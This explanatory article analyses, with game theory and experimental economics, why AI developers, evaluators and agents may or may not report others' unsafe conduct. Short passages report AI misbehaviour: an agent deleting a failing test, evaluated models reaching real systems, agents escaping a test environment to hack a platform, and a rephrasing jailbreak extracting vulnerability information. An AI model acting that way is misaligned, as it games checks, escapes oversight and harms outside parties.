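# Incentives to report other developers' or agents' unsafe behaviour

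## What it means to report someone else's unsafe behaviour

In AI safety, a reporter gives information about the unsafe behaviour of another party, the target, to someone who can act on it, who may be a regulator, an evaluator, the operator of a system, or the public. AI developers, outside organisations that test their models, and AI systems that work alongside one another can all come across such information, and all may have reasons to keep quiet about it.

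Suppose five developers, A to E, sell competing AI models. All five have promised to test, before each release, whether the new model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A is behind schedule and skips the test, which brings its release forward by six weeks. B's engineers discover this when they compare A's model with their own and get answers that the test would have caught. B can tell a regulator, but it would have to assemble the evidence and pay lawyers, and it can expect A to examine B's next release just as closely. If the regulator makes A run the test and fix the model, the danger falls for everybody, and C, D and E benefit without spending anything. If B keeps quiet, it saves the expense but still bears its share of the risk.

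### Who reports on whom

B's report would be one developer's report on another. Developers can learn a good deal about their rivals by trying out their public models, hiring their staff and selling to the same customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) studies what US competition law allows AI companies to do together. It lists joint testing and sharing information about incidents and near-misses among the possible forms of cooperation. A developer would learn more about its rivals' faults from either one.

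An evaluator reports on a client when a testing organisation tells outsiders what it found after a developer gave it access. If A had hired a firm to run the weapons test and then released the model before the firm finished, the firm would know more about what happened than B. But the firm may depend on A for access to the model, its fee, and permission to publish.

Agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools over many steps, can also report on each other. If two agents are working on the same program and one deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault, the other can see the deletion in the shared files and notify the person who runs the system. An agent has no market share to lose, but reporting takes time from its own task, and its training and instructions may make it more or less likely to report. It is not obvious how far an economics of reporting based on people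 and firms applies to agents.

The subject here is reporting by developers about rivals, by evaluators about clients and by agents about other agents. A whistleblower in the ordinary sense is one person reporting the organisation that employs them, and many countries have laws against dismissing such people. Whistleblowing is a useful comparison because it has a much older body of law and research.

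Regulators would need all of these reporters less if they could observe the conduct themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks, policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for emerging risks. The report also found no standardised external audits of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, the documents that set out what they will test for and how they will respond to the results.

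### Reports, self-reports and punishments

If A tells the regulator that it skipped the test, A is self-reporting. Existing rules on incident reporting mostly cover self-reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two sets of these rules. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers serious incident reporting for the most advanced models, and California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements on safety frameworks and incident reporting. The incident sharing in Felstead's list is also largely self-reporting, but to rivals.

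Reporting one's own unsafe behaviour and reporting someone else's call for different incentives. A developer that reports itself knows the facts, chooses when to disclose them, and bears any penalty. A developer that reports another knows only some of the facts, may be wrong, and may have a commercial motive to make a false accusation. It doesn't bear the penalty, but it has to pay lawyers, use staff time and strain its relationship with the developer it reports. A rule that makes developers more willing to report their own failures could therefore leave them no more willing to report each other's.

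A report only passes on information, whereas a punishment makes A worse off through B's own act, such as cutting off a service that A's engineers buy from B. After a report, the regulator may fine A, quietly ask it to run the test, or take no action, and B bears the burden of reporting in every case. Much of the relevant theory and experiment is about punishment. In a typical laboratory game, a player pays a fee, and someone whose offence is plain to see is certain to be fined. B can't count on the offence being plain or on a fine following, so results about people who punish are only indirect evidence about parties that report.

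### Why safety is partly a public good

A public good is a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists usually look for a good that is non-rival (one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else) and non-excludable (nobody can keep non-payers from enjoying it). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates non-excludability with a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting.

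A low risk of an AI catastrophe has both properties. If A's model helps nobody to start an epidemic, people who have never used it are as safe as A's customers, and A cannot charge them for that safety. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) draws the usual economic conclusion that markets may supply too little safety, because a company pays for its own safety measures but cannot capture all of the benefit.

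Developers have an ordinary commercial reason to provide only some kinds of safety. Customers will pay for a model that does not leak confidential files, for example. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates the other kind with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars that might have had a brake fault. Buyers care whether their brakes work, so Volkswagen has to care too. But faulty brakes also endanger pedestrians, who are not party to the sale, and companies tend to neglect harm to people in that position unless liability law or regulation makes them pay for it. The weapons test in the hypothetical almost exclusively protects people who, like the pedestrians, are not the company's customers.

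The five developers also share a narrower good, their industry's reputation. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes the damage that an AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident would do to all AI companies. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.) Even if D and E test carefully, they can lose customers or face a hostile regulator because of A. That gives them a selfish reason to care about A's conduct, though each would still prefer that someone else dealt with it.

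### Why skipping a test can pay

Competition makes the neglect worse. Askell and colleagues explain that testing takes money and time, and that a delay hurts a company more if the first to market gains the most. The first company can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and can hire scarce researchers before others do. When A drops its test, A's chance of coming first rises and everyone else's falls, so B, C, D and E now have a reason to drop theirs. If they all do, the companies will finish in about the same order as before, but all five models will be more dangerous. Every company would have preferred that they all test.

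The argument assumes that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage, which Askell and colleagues concede may not be true. Late entrants sometimes do better, because they can copy the leader's research and know more about the market. Drug companies also gain from speed, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make these companies bear more of the cost of failures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies similar counterweights and cautions that competition does not always reduce safety.

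Two firms that care only about profit may still hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, the only equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither firm gains by abandoning alone) is pacing, where they avoid getting ahead of safety research. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

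In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The model does not include skipped tests, but a developer can hide those too, and a report from someone who knows about them is one way to reveal them.

### Free-riders, and free-riders on enforcement

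A free-rider enjoys a public good without contributing to it. In *Punish or perish?*, the mathematician Karl Sigmund describes a laboratory game that shows the temptation to free-ride. Six anonymous players get $10 each and may put it into a common pool. The experimenter triples the pool and divides it equally among all six, whether or not they contributed. If everybody contributes the full $10, each player leaves with $30. But each dollar in the pool returns only 50 cents to the player who put it there. A player who keeps the $10 while the other five contribute leaves with $35, and the others leave with $25. If all six keep their money, each leaves with only the original $10. A is like the player with $35 because it benefits from the safety that the other developers' tests maintain but doesn't pay for its own tests.

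The threat of punishment can change A's calculation, but someone has to carry it out, and the whole group benefits. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011) therefore treat a system of sanctions as a public good in its own right in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*. The same reasoning applies to B's report. Once the regulator has acted on it, everyone benefits from the lower risk, and B cannot limit that benefit to those who helped. B may gain commercially from A's delay, but so may C, D and E, which also compete with A.

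Suppose C also knows about the skipped test and says nothing. C is then a second-order free-rider, a party that behaves well but leaves the burden of punishing or reporting offenders to others. It is not free-riding on safety itself, because it has run every test it promised to run. Fear of retaliation makes staying silent more tempting, as *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) points out for people who might punish their peers. Second-order free-riders are also hard to spot. In a year when all five developers run all their tests, there is nothing to report, so nobody can tell whether C would have spoken up.

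The temptation to free-ride depends on the size of the group and the size of the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that tend to produce free-riding: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member probably loses more by contributing than they gain from it, and one member's choice hardly affects what the others do. The entry quotes David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people cannot, because each tries to leave the burden to the rest.

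Hume argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand people cannot, and a group of five developers is closer to the two. If a disaster would ruin a developer along with everyone else, that developer may benefit from reporting unsafe behaviour even if nobody shares the burden. It would still prefer that another developer made the report, a situation game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. People also sometimes refuse to contribute out of pride, even when they would benefit from contributing, because they do not want others to exploit their effort.

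Groups can punish their members in two broad ways. In peer punishment, a member accepts a loss to impose a larger loss on another member. B would be doing this if it stopped selling its service to A, provided that A suffered more from losing the service than B did from losing a customer. In pool punishment, members contribute in advance to a common institution that punishes on their behalf. Sigmund and colleagues liken the pool to a contribution towards a police force, and peer punishment to taking the law into one's own hands. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) also distinguishes the two by timing, since peer punishers act individually after the offence, while members contribute to a pool beforehand.

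Advance payment makes second-order free-riders visible. If the five developers agree to fund an inspectorate and C does not pay, its share is missing whether or not anyone has skipped a test. But the inspectorate costs money even in years when nobody offends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, penalties of any kind replace one free-rider problem with a more tolerable one, in which the group spends resources on watching and punishing that better motivated members could have saved.

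B's report falls somewhere between peer and pool punishment. Like a peer punisher, B acts alone after the event and bears the burden itself, but any penalty comes from a regulator that others fund. If that funding covers penalties but not detecting unsafe behaviour, the regulator still needs someone like B to report it, just as police rely on people who call them. C can still stay silent.

Whether anyone in B's position will speak up therefore depends on the answers to three questions. Who bears the burden of reporting, and can others be brought to share it? What do game-theoretic models predict about parties that could enforce a rule even when doing so leaves them worse off, and do people in experiments behave as predicted? What changes if all five developers submit their models to a shared evaluator, a testing organisation or test system that examines the models of several developers? B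 would no longer have to look for A's omissions, but the evaluator would have to decide whether to report a client.

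## Who pays for a report, and who gains from it

Reporting would burden B, the developer that noticed A's skipped test, in several ways, and some of that burden would come before B knows whether there is anything to report. It would also burden others, including some that had no part in the decision.

### What a report costs

The first cost is detecting the failure. B paid its engineers to compare the two models, and also paid for every earlier comparison that found nothing. Those harmed by a failure may not notice it. During evaluations in 2026, three of Anthropic's Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations because a configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when a competitor's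 disclosure prompted it to search its own transcripts. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on what an AI agent gives up to detect an unsafe option in another agent's case. Each agent is responsible for one case, and it can either answer the question about that case or make a query. The query reveals which option is unsafe in another agent's case, but nothing about the agent's own case.

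B then has to verify what it found. A strange answer from A's model might come from a skipped test or from a test that A ran badly, and B can't see A's records. The regulator and A will also spend time checking. Even when the facts are clear, people may disagree about how serious they are. In June 2026 Amazon's researchers found that rephrasing a question could get Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, to produce information about software vulnerabilities. Amazon took the finding to the White House, an export control followed, and Anthropic took the model offline. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models could find the same ones, according to Roytburg's *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026). Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that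 the researchers had asked only what normal defenders would ask.

A rival probably needs better evidence than other reporters, because people suspect its motives. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has accused AI firms of trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that large US developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial lead. Ferguson and Stokel-Walker are both discussing general warnings, but a regulator that discounts those is unlikely to take one company's accusation against another at face value.

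To be believed, B may have to reveal how it knows. If one of A's former engineers told B about the test, the report could expose that engineer to a lawsuit. If B relied on its own testing methods, A will learn those methods and can prepare its next model for them.

B also takes on legal risk, because A might sue for defamation or claim that B's testing broke the terms of use for A's model. If B first discusses its findings with C, both have to consider competition law. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would give developers a narrow exemption from that law when they share information about threats. Immunity of this kind would reduce B's legal risk but not the other burdens of reporting.

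B also bears most of the retaliation and lost cooperation. A could refuse to sell to B, and it might stop sharing information about incidents even if it doesn't want revenge. Sometimes the reporter owns part of the company its report damages. Roytburg notes that Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, and that more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter was due to Anthropic.

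The last harm is suspicion of the whole industry, which falls on C, D and E whether or not they speak up. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company's platform. The defendants are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The complaint also lists incidents involving Anthropic's models, so it does not rest only on association with OpenAI. The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, though Walker reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the July incident. After Amazon's report, one person told Axios that the government's response amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" for everyone, but an official said the administration did not see other models as national security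 threats.

### What the reporter can gain

A report may slow a competitor down. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, observed that Amazon is behind in the race to build the best models and so loses little if the leader stumbles. Roytburg also gives the charitable explanation that Amazon's researchers were genuinely alarmed. Either motive would have led to the same report, so we can't tell from the report which one was behind it.

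The reporter also protects itself from a shared accident and from the public anger that would follow.

Reputation is a third gain. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly described the company that reported Fable 5 as a highly credible and trusted partner, according to Fortune (2026). It is hard to say how much such recognition is worth to a reporter, but Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, measured its effect in a small experiment. One member of each group missed out on a $10 bonus, and only one other member had to give up a little money to help. When helping cost $1, 22% of participants wanted to be the donor even if someone else would do it. This rose to 36% when the experimenters promised to identify donors to everyone in the room. When helping cost $4, recognition raised the share only from 15% to 19%, which is within the margin of error. Praise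 may therefore do little to encourage a report that costs the reporter millions.

The losses and gains from a report depend heavily on who makes it. The entries below are rough judgements. "Monitor" means an organisation paid to look for failures.

| | Rival developer | Paid monitor | Victim | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the failure | Expensive, because it sees only released models | Its fee covers the work | May never notice | Cheap in shared files, but takes time from its task |
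| Verifying it | Hard without the target's records, and others doubt its motives | Easier with direct access | Has evidence of damage, perhaps not of the cause | Easy for a plain act such as deleting a test |
| Revealing how it knows | Exposes sources and test methods | Little to hide, unless its contract forbids disclosure | May have to open its systems to investigators | Little, since logs record what it saw |
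| Legal exposure | Defamation, terms of use, competition law | Breach of confidentiality | Low | Falls on its operator |
| Retaliation | Scrutiny, lawsuits, refusal to deal | Loss of access or of the next contract | Low, unless it depends on the target's service | The other agent may obstruct it |
| Lost cooperation | Joint testing, supply, investment | Work from this client and perhaps others | Perhaps a supplier | Help with a shared task |
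| Suspicion of the industry | Bears a share | May bring it more work | Little effect | Operators may restrict all agents |
| Slowed rival | Gains, as do other rivals | No gain | No gain | No gain, unless its instructions make it compete |
| Protection from a shared accident | A small share of a large benefit | A small share | Large, if the harm could recur | Goes to its operator and the public |
| Reputation | For vigilance, or for informing on partners | Better with the public, perhaps worse with clients | Sympathy, or embarrassment | Little, unless someone keeps a record |

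A monitor may be well placed to report unsafe behaviour, because it has already done the work of detecting it and has no product competing with the target's. However, it depends on its client. A watchdog without clients avoids that problem but has to work from public evidence. The Midas Project, one such watchdog, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, and might therefore have broken California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, but finding A's skipped test would have required better access.

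### When reporting pays

Three quantities decide whether a self-interested party will report. Call its cost c, its own share of the harm avoided b, and any other private gain, such as new customers or a better reputation, g. The party reports if

g + b > c.

All three are expected values, so an even chance that the regulator will ignore the report halves b but hardly lowers c.

From society's point of view, the report is worth making if

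H > c + e,

where H is the harm avoided for everybody and e is the cost to others, including the regulator's time and the wait that A's customers face. Most of g drops out, because a customer that B wins from A is a customer that A loses.

Suppose that reporting would cost B $15 million and gain it $2 million in reputation, and that B would bear 1% of any harm. B will report only if its share of the harm exceeds $13 million, so the total harm must exceed $1.3 billion. If e is small, a report would benefit society overall once the harm exceeded $15 million. B's threshold is almost 90 times that amount, so it stays silent about every danger between the two figures.

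B can also have too much incentive to report. If delaying A would earn B an extra $20 million, B has a reason to report A's omission even if it endangered nobody. Commercial rivalry can make up for B's small share of a report's benefit, but it encourages B to report whether or not the report is worth making.

For an agent, g, b and c can only stand for whatever its training and instructions lead it to weigh.

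### The volunteer's dilemma

Now suppose that several developers know about the failure and that b is larger than c for each of them, so any one of them would report if it alone knew. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a single-round game, whereas many models of second-order free-riding follow a population over time.

Each of N observers decides whether to report, at the same time as the others and without consulting them. If at least one reports, all of them receive b, and each one that reports loses c, which is more than zero and less than b. If nobody reports, they all get nothing.

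The game has N equilibria in which one observer reports and the rest stay silent. These are efficient, but nothing in the game tells the observers which of them should do it. If they are all alike and can't communicate, the natural prediction is the equilibrium in which each reports with the same probability. Let q be the probability that an observer stays silent. An observer that reports gets b − c for certain. One that stays silent gets b unless all N − 1 others are silent too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). An observer will leave its choice to chance only if both options pay the same on average:

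b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1)).

Rearranging gives q^(N−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). Nobody reports if all N observers stay silent, and the probability of that is

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

The table gives the results when the reporter's loss is one fifth of each observer's benefit from the report, and when it is four fifths.

| Observers | Each one reports, c/b = 0.2 | Nobody reports, c/b = 0.2 | Nobody reports, c/b = 0.8 |
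|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 76% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 78% |
| Very many | close to 0% | 20% | 80% |

Extra observers make silence more likely. Whatever the size of the group, an observer is indifferent between reporting and staying silent only if the chance that all the others stay silent equals c/b. In a larger group each observer is more likely to stay silent, so the chance that everyone does rises towards c/b. The cost matters far more than the number of observers. When the cost is a fifth of the benefit, going from two observers to ten raises the chance that nobody reports from 4% to 17%. Keeping two observers but raising the cost to four fifths of the benefit raises it from 4% to 64%.

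The observers also gain nothing from the chance to free-ride. Each gets b − c on average, the same as it would get by always reporting.

### When the observers differ

Real observers face different costs. Suppose only B and C know about A's test, and reporting it would cost B 10% of the benefit and C 60%. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each one's probability of reporting must leave the other indifferent between reporting and staying silent, so C reports 90% of the time and B only 40%. It is hard to believe that the party with the higher cost would report more often. If B and C know each other's costs, they may well settle on a different equilibrium, in which B always reports and C never does. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) describes an experiment by Healy and Pate, with groups of two and six, in which people with higher costs volunteered less. It might therefore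 solve the problem if everyone could see who had the lowest cost, but developers are unlikely to know each other's legal and commercial risks.

Some observers may not be willing to report at all. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, analyses a game in which some people would act if they were alone, others would not, and the mix is unknown. Suppose c/b = 0.2 for the willing. If 20% of observers are willing, a lone observer reports 20% of the time. In a group of five, at least one reports 67% of the time, because the willing know they can't count on the rest. If 95% are willing, a lone observer reports 95% of the time, but a group of five produces a report only 87% of the time. Campos-Mercade checked the idea against 80 studies of bystanders. A person in need was more likely to get help from a group in 48 of them, and from a lone bystander in 32. Groups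 tended to do worse when a lone bystander helped more than about 80% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies when observers can't tell whether others have seen the failure. With c/b = 0.2, B should stay silent only if there is at least an 80% chance that someone else will report. Suppose each of four other observers has a 20% chance of having noticed. Even if everyone who notices would report, the chance that at least one does is only 59%, so B should report. If B knew that all four had noticed, it would report only a third of the time. B is therefore more willing to report when it doubts that the others have noticed, but if B also had a 20% chance of noticing, there was a 33% chance that none of the five would notice.

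Whether anyone volunteers depends largely on how people respond to unknown odds. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, assumes that some players dislike such odds and finds that at least one player is certain to volunteer once the group is large enough.

Observers may also be unable to tell whether someone has already reported. Making reports visible would avoid duplicates but give everyone a reason to wait. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for someone to volunteer, and the round ended as soon as one person did. About 84% of groups found a volunteer, and in roughly two thirds of those cases the person volunteered in the last moments. A similar delay in reporting matters if A is about to release its model.

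A rival's commercial gain affects the reporting game in one of two ways. If slowing A helps B, C, D and E equally, the gain adds to b for each of them whether or not it reports. With five observers, doubling b in this way would cut the chance that nobody reports from 13% to about 6%, but each would still prefer that another observer report. If the gain goes only to the reporter, as reputation does, it reduces c instead. Once the gain is larger than c, everyone reports and the dilemma disappears. The regulator may then receive five reports of the same failure, or reports of failures that never happened. According to The Decoder, five companies besides Amazon reportedly contacted the government about Fable 5.

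*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) supports the distinction with an experiment. One player proposed how to divide a pot of money among several others, and only some of them, the insiders, knew how big it was. When the pot was small, insiders had a selfish reason to reveal its size, because outsiders might otherwise reject a fair offer that looked stingy. When it was large, only concern for the outsiders could explain speaking up. Close to 60% of insiders spoke up when no one else could, whatever the size of the pot. When another insider could also speak up, the share fell to 20% for large pots. The experiment found no such fall for small pots, even though speaking up still cost money.

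### How people play the game

Kopányi-Peuker tested the basic game on 648 people in laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia. They played once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100, and knew the size of their group. If anyone volunteered, every member received €10, and each volunteer paid €5 in some groups and €8 in others.

At the lower cost, the equilibrium prediction is that about 30% of people will volunteer in groups of three, about 5% in groups of 15 and under 1% in groups of 100. The actual figures were 31%, 20% and 21%. All 12 groups of 15 and all four larger groups had a volunteer, although in theory each group of 15 had at best an even chance of getting one. People in large groups evidently relied on one another much less than the equilibrium requires.

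A third of the groups of three had no volunteer when volunteering cost €5, close to the 35% that theory predicts. At €8, 59% had none, somewhat below the predicted 72%.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, gave people 20 rounds to learn the game, in groups of 2 to 12. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but the share of groups with no volunteer also fell, although it was predicted to rise. According to *Application*, an online textbook chapter that fits a model to their data, volunteering dropped from an estimated 67% in pairs to 20% in groups of 12, while the equilibrium predicts 75% and 12%. Goeree and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in people's choices. If people sometimes choose the worse option, especially when the two options pay almost the same, a large group will have a few more volunteers than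 predicted, and one volunteer is enough. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), the wider literature shows that individuals usually volunteer less in larger groups, but experiments typically do not find that larger groups fail more often.

In real work, group size may not affect whether people volunteer. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people online to rate comments for hate speech. They then asked for one volunteer per team to rate another 30, which would earn everybody on the team €0.90. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Team size did matter when the researchers told other workers that the extra ratings served no purpose beyond the bonus. Engineers who believe that a report could prevent a catastrophe may behave more like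 the first set of workers.

At a developer, however, managers and lawyers make the decision, and they are less likely to volunteer by mistake or out of a sense of duty. There are also few leading developers, and only some will notice any given failure, so their position is closer to that of the groups of three than the groups of 100. At the lower cost, the groups of three failed about as often as theory predicts.

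## Peer punishment and the second-order free-rider problem

In models of peer punishment the offender is a player, unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, where the offender makes no decisions and a single report removes the danger. The offender decides whether to offend after considering how the others may respond, and they decide whether responding is worth the loss to themselves. Most predictions about second-order free-riding come from these models. The usual starting point is a public goods game in which players can pay to reduce one another's earnings.

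### A worked example

Each player starts with E units and puts some of them, g, into a common pot. Every unit in the pot pays a units to every player, including the one who put it there. A player therefore earns

E − g + a × (everyone's contributions added together).

Economists call the game linear because each unit contributed returns the same amount, a, to each player, however much is already in the pot. With n players, the game is a dilemma if a is less than 1 and n × a is more than 1, as in Sigmund's six-player game, where a is 0.5.

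Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, each have 20 units, and a is 0.4. Contributing stands for running the safety tests in full. After seeing who contributed, any developer may spend one unit to take three from another.

| | A earns | B earns | C and D each earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| A contributes nothing | 44 | 24 | 24 |
| A contributes nothing and B punishes it | 32 | 20 | 24 |

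A gains 12 by withholding, because it keeps 20 units and loses only the 8 that they would have returned to it. Each of the others loses 8. To cancel A's gain, B has to take 12 units from it, which costs B 4. (Strictly, B must take slightly more than 12 before A prefers to contribute.)

If the game ends there, B gains nothing from spending its 4 units, because A has already made its choice and the punishment adds nothing to the pot. A can predict this, so it has no reason to fear punishment from a purely self-interested B.

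### When punishing pays for itself

If the same four play again and A now contributes, B, C and D each earn 8 more than if A had kept withholding. B paid 4 for this gain, while C and D paid nothing.

Whether B comes out ahead depends on how long the group stays together. Let w be the probability that another round follows the current one, and suppose that one punishment makes A contribute for the rest of the game. The expected number of further rounds is w/(1 − w), so punishing pays if

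8 × w/(1 − w) > 4,

which means that w must be more than one third. If the effect wears off after one round, w must be more than one half. If the players move to new groups after each round, the benefit of A's better behaviour goes to strangers, and B gets nothing back.

Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, gives a more general condition. Let p be the cost of a punishment and q the loss that it imposes. Contributing one unit has a net cost of c to the offender and brings a benefit of b to each other player. An offender prefers to contribute once the expected punishment exceeds c, so a punishment of q produces about q/c extra units of contribution, each worth b to the punisher. Punishing pays if

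q × b/c > p.

In the example, c is 0.6 and b is 0.4, so each unit B spends returns 2. In a common laboratory version, with three players and a pot the experimenter doubles, each unit returns 6. Roberts concludes that much of the punishment researchers have called altruistic may serve the punisher's own interest.

The result depends on each unit spent on punishment deducting three from the offender, a ratio that Roberts observes experimenters use without justifying it. Outside the laboratory, an offender can retaliate. If retaliation makes B lose as much as A, B has to give up 12 units to change A's behaviour and gets back only 8 a round, so it needs at least two rounds of good behaviour from A to profit. A developer that stops serving a rival loses a customer, and it is hard to say whether the rival loses three times as much.

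Even when B would gain overall from punishing, B would rather C did it. With one more round to come, the three contributors face the volunteer's dilemma again, with a benefit of 8 and a cost of 4. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, each punishes with 29% probability, and there is a 35% chance that nobody does. Roberts likewise expects a lasting mixture of punishers and non-punishers. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) had already found that punishment with a net benefit to the punisher can spread at first but never becomes more than moderately common.

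### Why punishers disappear

In evolutionary models, each player follows a fixed strategy and need not calculate which one is best. Strategies that earn more become more common, either because successful individuals have more offspring or because others copy them. Copying is the more natural interpretation for companies, which imitate profitable rivals.

Suppose a large population contains three types. Defectors contribute nothing. Cooperators contribute but never punish. Punishers contribute and, for each defector they meet, spend 4 units to reduce that defector's earnings by 12. The players form random groups of four, play once and then separate. If x is the share of defectors, a punisher meets 3x of them on average, so it earns 12x units less than a cooperator. The difference is 0.6 units a round with 5% defectors and zero with none, and punishers never earn more than cooperators.

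When there are no defectors, cooperators and punishers behave identically, so their shares change only by chance. This drift matters because punishers keep defectors out. A defector gains 12 by withholding and loses 36y to punishment, where y is the share of punishers, so defecting is profitable once y falls below one third. Each new defector then gives punishers more to punish, which lowers their payoffs and makes them disappear faster. Eventually only defectors remain. A lone punisher can't reverse this, because its contribution and three punishments leave it with −4, while defectors in other groups keep their 20.

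In practice, punishers can become less common even without drift. Panchanathan and Boyd explain in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004) that people who mean to contribute sometimes fail because of illness or accident. Punishing these failures puts punishers at a steady disadvantage, even in a population with no deliberate defectors.

Several sociologists and psychologists identified the problem before these models existed. Pamela Oliver pointed out in 1980 that somebody has to use their own resources to provide the rewards and punishments that get people to contribute. Toshio Yamagishi treated a sanctioning system as a public good in 1986, and Douglas Heckathorn analysed the second-order free-rider problem under that name in 1989.

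Roberts reaches a more hopeful result because his groups stay together and his defectors respond to punishment. In his simulations, punishers spread even when everyone starts as a defector who never punishes. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* helps explain the disagreement by separating two functions of punishment, which are to reduce the offender's earnings relative to everyone else's and to make the offender contribute. Only the first is possible in groups that play once. Leading AI developers deal with one another year after year, so the pessimistic model probably exaggerates their problem. But B still earns less than C whenever B punishes, which would matter to a company whose investors compare the two.

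### Punishing those who do not punish

One remedy is for B to punish C and D as well. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this kind of rule a metanorm, a norm about enforcing other norms, and simulated it in 1986. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005), Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt his simulation and ran it for much longer.

The simulation has 20 players. When a player defects, it gains 3 points and each of the others loses 1. The chance that each other player notices a defection varies between opportunities, and the player knows that chance before deciding whether to defect. Anyone who notices can punish the defector, which takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher. Each player's boldness sets how much risk of detection it will accept, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. After four rounds, the most successful players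 leave two copies of themselves, the least successful leave none, and a few traits change at random. Without a metanorm, the players almost always end up bold and unwilling to punish.

With the metanorm, a player can also give up 2 points to take 9 from anyone it sees ignoring a defection. Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations, and the norm against defecting became established every time. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

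The reason is that when the norm is strong, players defect only if they are very unlikely to be seen. Anyone who sees such a defection is just as unlikely to be caught ignoring it. Ignoring it is therefore safe, while punishing it would lower the player's own payoff, so players become less vengeful, and then bolder. B may be in this position when its engineers find that A skipped a test, because nobody can punish B for keeping quiet if nobody knows that B knows.

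Axelrod's result also depended on very severe penalties. In one round a player can gain 3 from defecting but lose as much as 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo divided both the cost and the size of these second-level punishments by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. They consider the milder figures more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting but seldom at those who fail to grumble. Raising the gain from defecting from 3 to 10 surprisingly made the norm more stable, because more players were tempted to defect in plain view and those who ignored defections were caught more often. All these results assume that a player who punishes defectors is equally ready to punish those who ignore them. Galan and Izquierdo expect that the norm would fail in the long term anyway if the two traits could vary separately.

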